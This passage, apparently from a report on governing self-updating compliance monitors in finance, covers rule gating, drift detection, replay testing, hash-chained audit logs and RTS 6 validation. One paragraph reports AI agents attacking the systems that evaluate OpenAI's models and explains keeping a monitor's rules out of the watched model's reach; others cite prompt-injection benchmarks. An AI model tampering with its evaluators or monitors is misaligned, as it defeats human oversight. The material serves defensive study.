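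A good gate would be harder to build for the bank, though. A benchmark comes with a way to tell whether the agent succeeded, but a bank has the selective-feedback problem. If its stored cases are all past alerts, the gate can't test whether a new rule catches breaches that the old rules missed. The Harness has a similar gap, since it stores a session only after finding a failure. Below-threshold testing could supply some of the bank's missing cases.

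Testing a rule live is also riskier for a monitor that blocks real payments than for an agent working on benchmark tasks. Until the gate accepts a new rule, the bank would do better to log the payments the rule would have blocked without blocking them, much as security teams test intrusion prevention in simulation mode.

(One of the researchers, Ranganath Krishnan, works at Capital One's AI lab. The paper states that the bank doesn't use the method and has no plans to.)

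The study also assumes that the agent won't try to get around the gate, which isn't always a safe assumption. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes July 2026 incidents in which agents targeted the automated systems that evaluate OpenAI's models. The incidents were part of a wider break-in that OpenAI called a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Researchers in AI control, who study how to use AI models safely even when nobody can be sure of their intentions, therefore keep a monitor's rules out of reach of the model it watches.

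### HarmonyGuard updates its own policies

Two systems from 2025 are closer to compliance monitors, because their rules limit what an agent may do. *HarmonyGuard* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) pairs a web-browsing agent with two others. A policy agent turns documents, such as an organisation's security rules, into a database of policies. A checking agent compares each step of the browsing agent's reasoning with those policies and the browsing agent's task, and suggests a correction if the step conflicts with either.

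When the checker finds a violation, the policy agent adds it to the database as an example of how to break that policy, unless it is more than 85% similar to an example already there. The list holds up to five examples for low-risk threats and up to ten for high-risk ones. Once the list is full, each new example replaces the oldest.

The policy's wording stays the same, but the checker also reads the examples, so new ones can change its decisions. This is closer to rewriting the rules than to tuning them, for the same reason that retraining a model can be. HarmonyGuard has full authority to change the examples because no person approves them, and it doesn't test how a new example affects other decisions. Chen and colleagues mention human supervision only as a possible addition for high-risk uses.

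The design also lets the checker supply its own evidence. If it flags a harmless step, that step becomes an official example of a violation, which could make another mistake more likely, but if it misses a violation, no example is added. Chen and colleagues saw part of this problem when they let the checker read the agent's full history instead of only the last two steps. The checker sometimes mistook an earlier violation for one in the current step, which led to unnecessary corrections and policy updates. The agent completed 4.2% of tasks without breaking a policy, compared with 6.0% when the checker read two steps.

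To measure the effect of the updates, Chen and colleagues compared HarmonyGuard with a version that never changed its policies. They used ST-WebAgentBench, which has 235 tasks with safety policies, and WASP, which has 84 tasks with malicious instructions planted in web pages. They also ran WASP with an agent that could read images. Updating the policies raised compliance in 5 of the 11 categories and made no difference in the other 6. The largest gain was from 67% to 90% in one WASP category, only about five more tasks out of 21. On ST-WebAgentBench, the gains were at most 1.7 percentage points.

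High compliance can also be misleading, because an agent that gets little done has fewer chances to break a rule. HarmonyGuard's agent complied with the policies in over 90% of the ST-WebAgentBench tasks, but it completed fewer than 9% of them while complying. Even with no protection, its compliance was at least 87% in every category.

Chen and colleagues then ran WASP three times to see whether HarmonyGuard would keep improving as its database grew. Converting their percentages back into tasks gives:

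| Round | Tasks that complied | Tasks completed while complying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 of 84 | 66 of 84 |
| 2 | 80 of 84 | 66 of 84 |
| 3 | 81 of 84 | 70 of 84 |

The HarmonyGuard paper describes the third round as the best, but it was best only for completed tasks, not for compliance. Compliance had little room to improve, but this was also an easy test of learning because HarmonyGuard had already met the same attacks twice. In one category, the agent complied in all 21 tasks in both of the first two rounds, then broke a policy in two of them in the third. This could be chance, especially as a language model judged compliance on WASP. But the Harness's protected cases are meant to catch this kind of damage, and HarmonyGuard has no such check.

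### CSAgent suggests changes to developers

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the authority with people. Its system, CSAgent, controls what an agent can do on a computer or phone. Before anyone uses an app with the agent, an AI model drafts policies from the app's documentation or code, and developers can review them. The policies depend on what the user is trying to do. For example, an agent clearing out temporary files can delete a file only if it is old enough and in a temporary folder. If the user asked the agent to delete a particular file, the agent can do so only if the user named the file and the system doesn't depend on it.

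Some rival systems have an AI model write new policies while the agent is working. To test how consistent such policies are, Gong and colleagues had a model write them several times for the same functions, at its least random setting. The average similarity between versions was only about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were more similar in structure (0.91) than in meaning (0.60). With a fixed set of policies, every user gets the same rules, and correcting a mistake once corrects it for everyone.

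CSAgent collects feedback as people use it. If a user tells it to go ahead with an action it was about to block, it records a possible fault in the policy. Users can also report actions it should have blocked. CSAgent analyses these records and suggests changes, which developers can adopt or edit. Developers therefore have change authority, and a user who lets an action through overrides the rule once without changing it. App updates are handled more automatically, with CSAgent itself writing, replacing or removing the affected policies when developers supply the details of an update.

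This feedback probably favours looser rules. CSAgent prompts the user every time it is about to block something, so users will report most wrong blocks. They will report a wrongly permitted action only if they notice it and make the effort. A developer who adopted every suggestion could gradually weaken the policies while believing, partly correctly, that users had asked for it.

Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on three benchmarks, covering agents that use text commands, software tools and phone screens. They compared it with a system that wrote its policies during the task:

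| Benchmark | Attacks that got past CSAgent | Attacks that got past policies written during the task |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBench (text commands) | 0.11% | 1.00% |
| AgentDojo (software tools) | 1.97% | 4.82% |
| AndroidWorld (phone screens) | 1.21% | 5.09% |

On AgentDojo, 47% of attacks succeeded against an agent with no protection. The paper's headline figure of 99.36% of attacks blocked by CSAgent is a geometric mean, which gives extra weight to the best result. The ordinary average is 98.9%, which is still very good. CSAgent also reduced the agents' performance on their normal tasks by 9.33% on average, partly because the test ended a task as soon as CSAgent blocked something, whereas a real user could have let it continue.

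These results come mainly from the original policies, and there is much less evidence on how well CSAgent improves its rules. After one round of refinement, CSAgent blocked all the remaining attacks on AgentBench and AndroidWorld. But those attacks had already exposed gaps in its policies, and blocking them on a second attempt is much easier than blocking new ones. Gong and colleagues also don't report whether the refined policies blocked more legitimate actions. A refinement that stopped every attack by forbidding the agent to delete files would have passed their test, but the Harness's gate would have rejected it if a protected case required deleting a file.

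## How to detect drift in a monitor's rules

Each rule that Luna kept on AppWorld had passed the gate, but by the last quarter of the tasks the rules were doing more harm than good. Testing every change is therefore not enough. A firm also has to check whether the monitor as a whole still enforces what somebody approved, which is harder because no single decision marks the point where it stopped doing so.

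### Three kinds of drift

In rule drift, the written rules change. For example, a monitor that can change its own threshold might raise it from 5% to 5.5% and then to 6% without anyone deciding that 6% is acceptable.

In decision drift, a monitor's decisions change even though the text of its rules stays the same. Retraining the model behind a suspicion score can cause this, and so can a change elsewhere in the firm. Suppose a rule exempts trades by "inactive" clients, and the sales team starts calling clients inactive after three months without a trade instead of twelve. The rule now exempts trades by many more clients.

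Rules can also go stale, becoming too lax or too strict because the obligation or the market has changed and the monitor hasn't. If a government adds 50 names to its sanctions list (the people and companies that banks may not deal with) and the monitor keeps using last month's list, it will let through payments that are now illegal. A £10,000 threshold for cash deposits goes stale more slowly. At 3% annual inflation, £10,000 will buy in 20 years what about £5,500 buys today, so the rule will flag more and more ordinary deposits.

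If a compliance officer studies the evidence and raises X to 6%, the change is approved and isn't drift, even though alerts fall just as they would if the monitor had raised X on its own. Only a record of the decision distinguishes the two cases, which is one reason to keep signed rule versions. The record should include the expected effect, because an officer who was told that the change would remove 2% of alerts hasn't really agreed to lose 30%.

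A fault that has been there since launch isn't drift either, because nothing has changed. A test that compares today's monitor with last year's will miss it, since both have the same fault.

### What normal-looking alerts can hide

The three failures that the FCA describes in *Market Watch 79* are good evidence of how long a monitor can fail before anybody notices. They are not examples of drift, though, because all three seem to date from launch.

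Firm A, whose news feed was off, went more than three years without an insider-dealing alert. It learned of the fault only when the FCA asked about suspicious trading that the firm had never reported. Counting alerts would have caught this. If a firm expects one alert a month on average, the chance of six months with none is about 0.25%.

Counting alerts would not have helped Firm B, because its faulty model kept producing a reasonable number of good ones. You can learn almost nothing from them about the cases a monitor doesn't flag. Firm B's past alerts would also have made a useless test set. The faulty code flagged a case only if the firm traded the bond on the day its price moved, so every past alert met that condition and the model would have passed the test perfectly.

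Firm C let some clients connect directly to a trading venue. For several years, it wrongly believed that a data feed was sending all of these clients' orders to its surveillance system. The system was raising alerts on the firm's other trades, which may have reassured everybody.

In January 2023, Starling Bank found that its automatic screening had checked customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list since 2017. The FCA later fined it £29 million for weak controls on financial crime. Very few customers are on a sanctions list, so a lack of matches would have looked normal. A better test than counting matches would be to run 20 random names from the official list through the live system. Even if only a quarter of the list were missing, all 20 names would match only 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰).

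In 2023 the FCA also reviewed how nine investment banks tested their models for detecting front-running, which is trading ahead of a client's order to profit from the price move it will cause. Most of the banks had formal procedures and ran some kind of test every year. The tests covered the model's settings, logic, code or data, but about half the banks concentrated on the settings. None of the faults at Firms A, B and C was in a setting. For example, changing the value of X would not have switched on Firm A's news feed.

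The FCA acknowledges that nine banks and one type of alert make a small sample. But the weaknesses haven't gone away. Reed Smith's *FCA outlines focus areas for buy side and sell side firms*, a law firm's summary of the regulator's 2026 priorities, lists incomplete data feeds, badly calibrated alerts and weak testing of surveillance models.

The FCA asks whether firms should run light tests often or deep tests rarely. If a fault can start on any day, a yearly test will find it after six months on average and a weekly one after three or four days. However, repeating a light test doesn't help if it can't detect the fault. Firms should probably do both and automate the light tests.

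Finding a fault quickly is of little use if the repair takes months. The FCA warned that approvals at some firms pass through several steps and take significant time, and asked whether this governance produces better results. Firms could speed up repairs by treating a return to the last approved version differently from a new change. Restoring that version should need only one person's agreement, not a committee's, because it has already been approved.

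### Four tests and what they miss

A firm can compare the text of the rules, compare decisions on stored cases, compare decisions on live cases, or look for breaches among the cases that raised no alert. No single test covers everything:

| Test | Rule drift | Decision drift | Stale rules | Fault since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare rule versions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Replay fixed cases | If it affects a stored case | If it affects a stored case | No | Only if people judged the cases independently |
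| Run two versions side by side | If decisions differ | If only one version changed | No | No, if both have the fault |
| Sample unflagged cases | If misses are common | If misses are common | If misses are common | If misses are common |

Comparing rule versions is the cheapest method. Every night, a program checks the live rules against the last approved copy and reports any differences, including those in thresholds, filters, exceptions and lists. This would catch X moving from 5% to 5.5% within a day. It works badly for a retrained AI model, because it may show that millions of numbers have changed but not what effect the changes have. It would also miss the new meaning of "inactive", because the definition is in the sales team's database and the rule still contains the same word.

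Replay tests whether a monitor's decisions have changed. The firm keeps a fixed set of cases with the approved version's decision on each, and regularly runs them through the live rules to compare the results. If a change affects 1 case in 500, a random set of 300 has only a 45% chance of including an affected case, while a set of 2,000 has a 98% chance. The firm has to choose cases deliberately to cover rarer situations. Tayebati and colleagues say that replay in their own system detects only the regressions that its stored cases exercise.

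The choice of cases therefore matters more than the number. The set should include confirmed breaches, false positives and some unflagged cases that investigators have checked. Some cases should come directly from the policy. For Firm B, somebody could have written a very simple example in which a client buys a bond on Monday, the price jumps on Wednesday and nobody at the firm trades it that day. The policy clearly calls for an alert in that case, but the model would not have produced one.

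Some AI models give different answers when given the same case twice. A firm should therefore first run the approved version twice on the same cases and measure how many decisions change. If 1% change between identical runs, a 1% change after an update is not evidence of drift.

A monitor can also pass a replay test when it has completely stopped working in live use. If Firm A had stored old trades together with the news stories about them, its rule would have raised all the right alerts in the replay, while the live system, which was receiving no news, raised none. At least a few test cases should therefore enter where real trades enter and pass through every feed.

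Running two versions side by side avoids some of this, because both check live activity but only one acts on it. Investigators then need to review only the cases where the two disagree. If the approved version flags 400 payments in a day, the current version flags 390, and 370 are on both lists, investigators have 50 payments to check for mistakes instead of the whole day's.

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) call for testing material model changes, including those that build up in models that recalibrate themselves. The test compares the model's output before and after the change with actual outcomes. The principles apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

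As with limits on small steps, the current rules have to be compared with the last version that a person approved. In *PS6/23* (2023), the policy statement that accompanied the principles, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to manage the risk that many small recalibrations add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Some respondents had complained that recalculating the test results automatically would take a lot of computing power and might be impractical for models such as those used in algorithmic trading. The regulator kept the expectation but moved it into its general rule on model changes. It also gave anti-money-laundering systems as an example of complex systems that could matter to a bank's finances, even when they are rule-based and don't count as models.

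Side-by-side tests can miss errors that both versions share. If both read the same faulty feed or use the same new definition of "inactive", their results will match but be wrong. The approved version also becomes outdated. After two years it may be unable to read a new type of payment, and then many of the differences will come from its own mistakes.

None of these three comparisons detects stale rules, because the monitor hasn't changed. The Federal Reserve's guidance covers this problem under ongoing monitoring, which checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. Changes in the law are easier to catch because governments publish them. A firm can list the legal provisions behind each detection rule and assign someone to review the rule when one of them changes. No public notice appears when money launderers change their methods, so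 the firm has to examine what the monitor lets through.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a monitor leaves a million cases unflagged in a year, and investigators review 300 of them at random and find no breaches. If 1% of the unflagged cases were breaches, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). At the usual 95% confidence level, the investigators therefore can't rule out a breach rate of about 1%, or 10,000 missed breaches.

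If investigators review a sample of cases and find no missed breaches, they can quickly estimate an upper limit on the rate of missed breaches by dividing 3 by the number of cases reviewed. The true rate could be zero. To lower the limit to 100 missed breaches in a million, they would have to review 30,000 cases and find none. At £50 a review, that would cost £1.5 million, compared with £15,000 for a sample of 300.

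The limit also holds only if investigators recognise every breach they see. If they recognise only half, the limit rises to about 2%, or 20,000 breaches.

Small samples are even worse at showing drift, because detecting it requires comparing two estimates. If the share of breaches among unflagged cases rises fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, a sample of 300 of those cases will still contain no breaches 22% of the time. If it contains one or two, the firm won't know whether the rate has risen or the breaches turned up by chance.

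Investigators can learn more by sampling where breaches are most likely. Below-threshold testing, for example, samples cases that fell just short of an alert. Firm B could have sampled trades in bonds that rarely change hands, where its model was weakest. If there were 5,000 such trades and a random 300 of them were clean, the group would probably contain at most about 50 missed breaches. But that estimate wouldn't cover the other 995,000 cases, and somebody has to suspect a weak spot before sampling it. A firm should therefore draw part of its sample at random from all cases.

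The sample must also come from the right records. To find the missing orders, Firm C would have had to sample from the trading venue's records, because those orders had never reached its own surveillance system.

### Adding up small shortfalls

Sampling is slow and expensive, so it helps to track the number of alerts between samples, which most firms already record. But that number varies from day to day, so a lasting fall of 10% is easy to mistake for a few quiet days.

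A cumulative-sum chart deals with this by adding the shortfalls together. Suppose a monitor should produce 100 alerts a day. The firm ignores the first 5 alerts of any day's shortfall, which is called the allowance, and adds the rest to a running total S:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + (100 − today's alerts) − 5)

The chart raises an alarm when S goes above 30. If the count falls to 90 and stays there, S rises from 0 by 5 each day (a shortfall of 10, minus the allowance of 5). S reaches 30 on day six, and the chart raises the alarm on day seven, when S reaches 35.

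Real counts are noisier. If alerts arrive independently and average 100 a day, the daily count typically varies by about 10 either way. By a standard approximation, the chart would then detect the fall to 90 in about six days on average, but would also raise a false alarm about once every four months. Raising the limit to 50 would reduce false alarms to about one every two and a half years, but detection would take about ten days. A simpler rule that raises an alarm only when a single day has fewer than 70 alerts would take more than two months on average to detect the same fall. In practice, alerts often come in clusters, for instance when one client triggers twenty, so a firm should set the limit using its own past data.

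The expected count has to stay fixed until a person changes it. Suppose the firm replaces the 100 with the average of the previous four weeks, and daily alerts fall by one each week. The count will be only about 2.5 below the recent average, which is inside the allowance, so the total won't build up. After a year the monitor will be producing 48 alerts a day instead of 100. A growing bank would do better to chart alerts per thousand payments, because if payments rise by a ninth while the share that the monitor flags falls by a tenth, the number of alerts stays at 100 and a chart of the count won't show the change.

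This chart can never work on a monitor that adjusts its threshold to produce exactly 100 alerts every day, because the shortfall is always zero and so is S. As with U.S. Bank's monthly quota, breaches could double without changing the count. The chart would also stay flat if the monitor began to flag entirely different people. The firm should instead chart something that the tuning doesn't hold constant, such as the threshold itself. If the threshold that produces 100 alerts rises from a score of 70 to 78, the firm should find out why.

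*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) simulates a version of this problem. A bank retrained its fraud model, and the new model treated one group of customers as riskier for no good reason. The bank then adjusted its threshold so that it still declined about 12.5% of payments. The share of genuine payments it declined rose from 11% to 25% for that group and fell from 11% to 5% for everybody else. Neither the overall decline rate nor fraud losses triggered an alarm in the 200 batches of payments after the change.

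One statistic did work. It measures whether the model's mistakes are close calls or confident errors, and it raised an alarm after 13 batches. With a weaker bias, it raised an alarm in only 83% of simulations, and those alarms took 65 batches on average. The statistic also requires the bank to know which payments were really fraudulent. The simulation had this information for every payment, but a real bank often never learns whether a payment it declined was genuine.

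### Watching decisions or re-running them

Aldridge and Krawciw's other simulation compares two ways of detecting decision drift in a trading policy rather than a compliance monitor. In each of 500 periods, the policy chose how much to trade, trading a little less when costs were high. From period 300, it reacted to costs six times as strongly. All its trades stayed within the firm's position limit, so a check on the limit would not have detected the change.

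The passive method only recorded the cost and the size of the trade in each period and measured how closely the two had moved together over the last 20 periods. The replay method could rerun the policy at a different cost, with everything else the same, to see what it would have done. This goes further than replaying stored cases as they were, because it changes one input at a time. Each method raised an alarm when its measure rose well above its earlier level.

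Replay detected the change after 7 periods, while passive observation took 55. Trade size depended on more than costs, so passive observation could detect the change only after the other influences averaged out. Replay compares two answers to the same situation, so those influences cancel immediately.

The gap between 7 and 55 comes from a single run and probably exaggerates replay's advantage. Over 30 runs with the same settings, replay averaged about 5.5 periods and the other method about 16, so replay was roughly three times as fast. The data were synthetic and the policy changed all at once. Aldridge and Krawciw did not test gradual drift, which a self-tuning monitor is more likely to produce. Neither method could have found a flaw in the originally approved policy.

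Even so, the reason for replay's advantage should apply to compliance monitors too. To check whether its monitor has become more lenient towards large payments, a bank could change the amount on one stored payment from £5,000 to £50,000 and see whether the score rises as much as it used to, instead of waiting for enough large payments to arrive. The bank can do this without seeing inside the model, but it needs permission to send the model test cases. Aldridge and Krawciw note that vendors' contracts don't yet routinely grant this permission, so a firm should ask for it before signing.

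### Can a monitor detect its own drift?

Having the monitor check itself would be simpler. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested a similar idea by having AI agents write programs for five kinds of task: two arcade games, a survival game, managing the capacity of a simulated web service, and compiling reports in AppWorld. The agents improved the programs until they scored well, and also wrote checks meant to raise an alarm if something the program relied on stopped being true.

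The researchers then kept the program the same but changed its environment, for example by altering what an action did or delaying some information. Rules go stale in the same way. The researchers counted a failure when the program lost more than half its original score.

The main agent, OpenAI's Codex, wrote checks that missed 52% and 55% of the failures in the two arcade games, 64% in the web service and 89% in AppWorld. The checks caught every failure only in the survival game, which had just eight. But when the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired about 90% or more of the missed failures in each of the three domains where they measured this.

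Checks from outside the programs did better. A general monitor, which learned what normal runs looked like and raised an alarm at anything unusual, missed 5% and 18% of the failures in the arcade games and none in the web service. But it also raised an alarm in more than half the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked. A firm with such a monitor would spend a lot of time investigating harmless changes.

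In those three domains, an even simpler rule worked well. It raised an alarm when the program's successes fell below half their usual number. It missed 7% to 9% of failures and rarely raised false alarms. A rule like this could work for card fraud, but not for money laundering, where nobody reports the monitor's failures. AppWorld is probably the closest comparison to money laundering, because a program there can't check whether its report is correct. The general monitor missed 61% of the failures in AppWorld, so an outside check isn't necessarily reliable.

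Clearer instructions greatly improved one agent's checks. When Cao and colleagues told Codex that its checks were the only thing that would call it back, the share of failures its new checks missed fell from 69% to 6% in one arcade game and from 95% to zero in AppWorld. Three open models told the same thing still missed 84% to 100%. A strong agent may therefore be able to write good checks for itself, but a firm can find out only by deliberately causing failures and counting how many the checks catch.

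### Keeping the reference cases out of reach

All these comparisons need a fixed baseline. For replay, the baseline is the set of reference cases and the right answer to each, and the monitor should not be able to change either.

Reference cases can be spoiled without anyone intending it. Suppose a firm saves storage by replacing its oldest reference case with each new alert, as HarmonyGuard does with its oldest examples. After enough alerts, the current monitor will have flagged every case in the set, and it will flag nearly all of them again in a replay. The replay would then reveal little drift, because it would be comparing the monitor with itself.

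The people a monitor watches can also influence it if it learns from their behaviour. If the reference cases come from the same recent behaviour, they will shift along with the monitor, and replaying them will show no drift. Cases from before the change, with answers that people decided independently, don't have this problem.

The monitor shouldn't be able to read the answers either. A self-tuning monitor that can read the 500 cases and their answers might settle on rules that get those 500 right and do worse on everything else. It is safer for a separate program to send the inputs mixed in with ordinary activity, collect the monitor's decisions and compare them with answers stored elsewhere. The firm should also hold some cases back and use them rarely, since a monitor that adjusts itself after every test will gradually fit its rules to the test cases, even if it is told only whether it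 passed.

Reference cases still need occasional updates, or they will become outdated. Investigators should add newly confirmed breaches, especially those the monitor missed, but keep the original cases so that old and new results stay comparable. If a change in the law makes an old answer wrong, a compliance officer can correct it and record the reason. The officer should then rerun the cases on both the approved version of the rules and the current one, because the approved version may now be wrong too.

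## How to audit a monitor that updates itself

Drift tests can reveal that a monitor's decisions have changed. An auditor, who usually arrives months later, also has to work out how they changed and whether anyone allowed the change. Suppose a court convicts a bank's customer of money laundering in October, and the regulator asks why the bank's monitor raised no alert about the customer on 9 March. The monitor has changed its own threshold 40 times since then, so nobody can answer from its current settings.

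### What the auditor has to reconstruct

The auditor first has to find out which rules were in force on 9 March. For each change that led to those rules, the auditor also needs to know who or what proposed it, what evidence supported it, who approved it, and which decisions would have been different without it.

Trading firms already have to keep part of this record. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's RTS 6, a firm must be able to determine, for each material change to its algorithmic trading software, what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The article doesn't require the firm to record the evidence for the change or its effect on decisions. It is also written for changes made by people, so it fits poorly when a monitor raises its own threshold.

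A fuller record is not much longer. Take the bank monitor that may move its alert threshold between 66 and 74 without asking, as long as a replay shows that it would lose no more than 5% of the alerts that led to a report:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Change | No. 2: alert threshold raised from 70 to 74 |
| In force from | 3 March 2026, 02:00:00 |
| Written to the log | 3 March 2026, 02:00:04 |
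| Proposed by | The monitor, version 5.1 |
| Reason | 186 of the last 190 alerts scoring 70–73 led to no report |
| Evidence | Replay of December to February: alerts fall from 1,050 to 860, and 4 of the 84 that led to a report disappear (4.8%) |
| Approved by | Nobody individually. The compliance officer approved the range 66–74 on 12 January |
| Who answers for it | The compliance officer |
| Decisions affected in March | 61 accounts raised no alert but would have done so at 70 |
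| How to undo it | Restore the threshold from change no. 1 and review the 61 accounts |

If the convicted customer is among the 61 accounts, the auditor has found the reason for the missing alert. Firms are most likely to leave this row out, because someone has to fill it in after the change by running March's accounts through the old rule. This takes minutes if the rule is a threshold, but with a retrained AI model the bank needs a working copy of the old model and the data used in each decision.

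It also helps to store the version number of the rules with every decision, including decisions not to raise an alert. An update may reach some of a firm's computers later than others, so an auditor can't always tell from the time of a decision which rules produced it.

### The data for a replay

RTS 6 requires a trading firm's surveillance system to be able to replay orders and transactions after the event. ESMA's *Replay functionality of surveillance systems* (2017) says that the firm doesn't have to store all the market data itself. It can leave outside data with exchanges, brokers or data companies if it can get the data back when it needs to run a replay.

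This saves a lot of storage, but the retrieved data may differ from what the monitor received at the time, because data companies correct their mistakes. If Citigroup replayed its $444 billion order with the correct prices, the warning would show the basket's real size, which it could not do on the day because prices were missing. A firm should therefore keep a copy of the data as it arrived, or at least enough to tell whether anyone has corrected it since.

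ESMA also pointed out that firms must keep their analysis of possible market abuse for five years, along with their reasons for reporting a case or not. This covers only the orders and transactions that somebody examined, but an auditor investigating a missed breach usually needs the data on a case that was never examined. A firm that keeps full records only for its alerts will have discarded the data the auditor most needs.

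### How a hash chain reveals edits

An employee might want to change the record after the customer's conviction, but a hash chain makes such a change hard to hide. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, which changes if the text changes even slightly. In a hash chain, the program calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so each one also depends on every earlier entry.

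The first three entries in the bank's log set the threshold to 70, 74 and 71. In a toy version, each fingerprint is the previous fingerprint plus the new threshold, with the sum multiplied by 37 and cut to its last three digits. For the first entry, (0 + 70) × 37 = 2,590, which gives 590. For the second, (590 + 74) × 37 = 24,568, which gives 568. For the third, (568 + 71) × 37 = 23,643, which gives 643.

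Now suppose the employee changes the second entry from 74 to 72, to make the increase look smaller:

| Entry | Original threshold | Original fingerprint | Threshold after the edit | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 590 | 70 | 590 |
| 2 | 74 | 568 | 72 | 494 |
| 3 | 71 | 643 | 71 | 905 |

The log still contains the fingerprint 568 for the second entry, but the auditor's calculation gives 494. If the employee replaces 568 with 494, the third fingerprint stops matching, so they would have to replace every later fingerprint too.

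The toy function has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so it would be easy to find another entry with the same fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible fingerprints. But however good the function is, somebody who controls the whole log can still edit an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain.

Two defences are common. The calculation can include a secret key, so only somebody with the key can produce valid fingerprints, though that person can still forge the log. The bank can also send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every night. An auditor who already has 643 will notice a chain that now ends in 905. The auditor will also notice if somebody deletes the last entry, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain that looks valid.

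A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If the bank's replay crashed halfway and the program recorded "4 of 84" anyway, the chain would preserve the wrong number. It would also have preserved the signatures on U.S. Bank's validations unchanged.

Checking the log's entries can't show that the log is complete. If the threshold goes up to 78 for a weekend and nobody records it, the other entries will still pass. A nightly comparison of the live rules with the log would catch the change unless somebody reversed it before the comparison ran. If a separate program stores the rules' version number with every decision, the auditor can also look for decisions made under a version that isn't in the log.

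### Fingerprints for AI agents

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026), short for "Know Your Agents", describes open-source software that applies these methods to AI agents. Quadri works for Veldt Labs, which makes the software.

The software takes a SHA-256 fingerprint of an agent's declared definition, which includes its standing instructions, the AI model it runs on, the tools it can use, its level of access and how much human oversight it should have. (The paper says the fingerprint covers 18 fields, but lists 19.) The fingerprint leaves out things like timestamps and usage counts, so it stays the same until somebody changes the definition. If it no longer matches the approved one, the software lists the fields that changed and asks for a review.

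Customers can also sign the fingerprint of a version they approve, and an auditor can check the signature with a public key. A valid signature is good evidence that someone with the signing key approved exactly that version, though it doesn't show whether they read it.

Each version has two timestamps, one for when the change happened and one for when the database stored it. A long gap between them may mean that the system was slow, a clock was wrong, or somebody backdated the change. Restoring an old version creates a new entry instead of deleting the later ones, so the auditor can still see the version the firm abandoned.

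A separate check compares how much autonomy an agent is supposed to have with how much it uses. Suppose a firm declares that a person will be involved in some of an agent's decisions, but the agent acts alone 90% of the time. The fingerprint is unchanged because nobody has edited the definition, but KYA records the type of oversight in each run and flags the mismatch. A similar check would help audit a compliance monitor whose changes officially need approval, by counting how many took effect without it.

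Quadri lists three kinds of change that the fingerprint misses:

- The company that supplies the AI model changes how it behaves, while the agent's instructions stay the same.
- One of the agent's tools starts returning different data.
- Somebody changes the documents that the agent looks things up in.

All three can change what a compliance monitor enforces. Firm A's dead news feed is close to the second. A firm that runs its own model can partly deal with the first by recording a fingerprint of the model file as well as its name, but a firm that rents a model over the internet usually can't. For the other two, a firm would have to test the monitor's decisions.

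For a compliance monitor, the list of fields would also need to include thresholds, filters and exceptions. A bank that copied the current list exactly could raise its threshold from 70 to 74 and keep the same fingerprint, unless the number was in the agent's instructions.

Quadri's tests mostly check that the software works as designed. For example, the hash chains stayed intact while 20 processes wrote to the database at once. The tests don't measure whether auditors who use KYA find more problems than auditors who don't. Quadri also says that good records don't make an agent safe, since an agent can fail catastrophically and leave an "immaculate evidence chain" showing exactly how it failed.

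### Annual validation under RTS 6

Somebody still has to read the records. Article 9 of RTS 6 requires trading firms to assess and validate themselves every year. The UK version, which changed most recently in October 2025, divides the work as follows:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the validation report | Risk management, with help from technical staff |
| Hear about any deficiencies | Compliance, from risk management |
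| Audit the report | Internal audit, if the firm has one |
| Approve the report | Senior management |
| Fix the deficiencies | The firm |

The report must cover the firm's trading systems and algorithms, how it governs and approves them, its plans for disruption, and its overall compliance with the law on algorithmic trading. Article 13 separately requires a yearly review of the surveillance system, including whether its parameters and filters are still adequate and how well it limits false positives and false negatives. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) tells firms to give a verdict on each relevant article of RTS 6, so a firm that follows it can't easily leave its surveillance system out of the report.

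The European Commission's rules leave an obvious gap because they require no audit of the report if a firm has no internal audit team, and a small firm may not have one. Senior management still has to approve the report, but managers who read only the report will not discover what its writers missed.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money, and found that some went further than the rules require by having outside auditors review their self-assessments. The auditors often made recommendations, which the firms tracked until they were resolved. Other firms left parts of RTS 6 out of their self-assessments or were slow to fix the problems they found. The FCA picked a small sample and didn't publish numbers for most findings, so it's hard to say how common any of this is.

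### Which changes count as material?

Many of these duties apply only to "material" changes, so whoever decides which changes are material also decides which get reviewed. The FCA found that most of the ten firms had a clear definition, but some had never written theirs down. A few avoided the problem by having a senior manager approve every change. Some also checked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial.

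That last check is especially important for a self-updating monitor, which may be classifying its own changes. The bank's threshold change removed 190 of 1,050 alerts, or 18%, though it might look minor because the threshold moved only four points and stayed in its approved range. A better definition of a material change would be based on its effect on decisions, for example any change that alters more than 1% of the results in a replay or causes the monitor to miss a confirmed breach it previously caught. A separate program could then classify the changes.

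ESMA's briefing uses the term broadly, for any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Its examples of changes that might call for new tests include different thresholds, different alert triggers and retraining a model. Like the Prudential Regulation Authority, ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up. The briefing is about trading algorithms and their controls, so it is only a guide for other monitors.

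On this view, a monitor that retunes itself every night could make a material change every night. Under Article 11 of RTS 6, someone chosen by senior management must review a material change before it reaches the firm's live trading environment. It isn't clear whether reviewing a range of values in advance would meet this requirement, or whether a surveillance system is always part of that environment. A firm that relies on advance approval should ask its regulator before an audit.

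### Independence and access to vendors' systems

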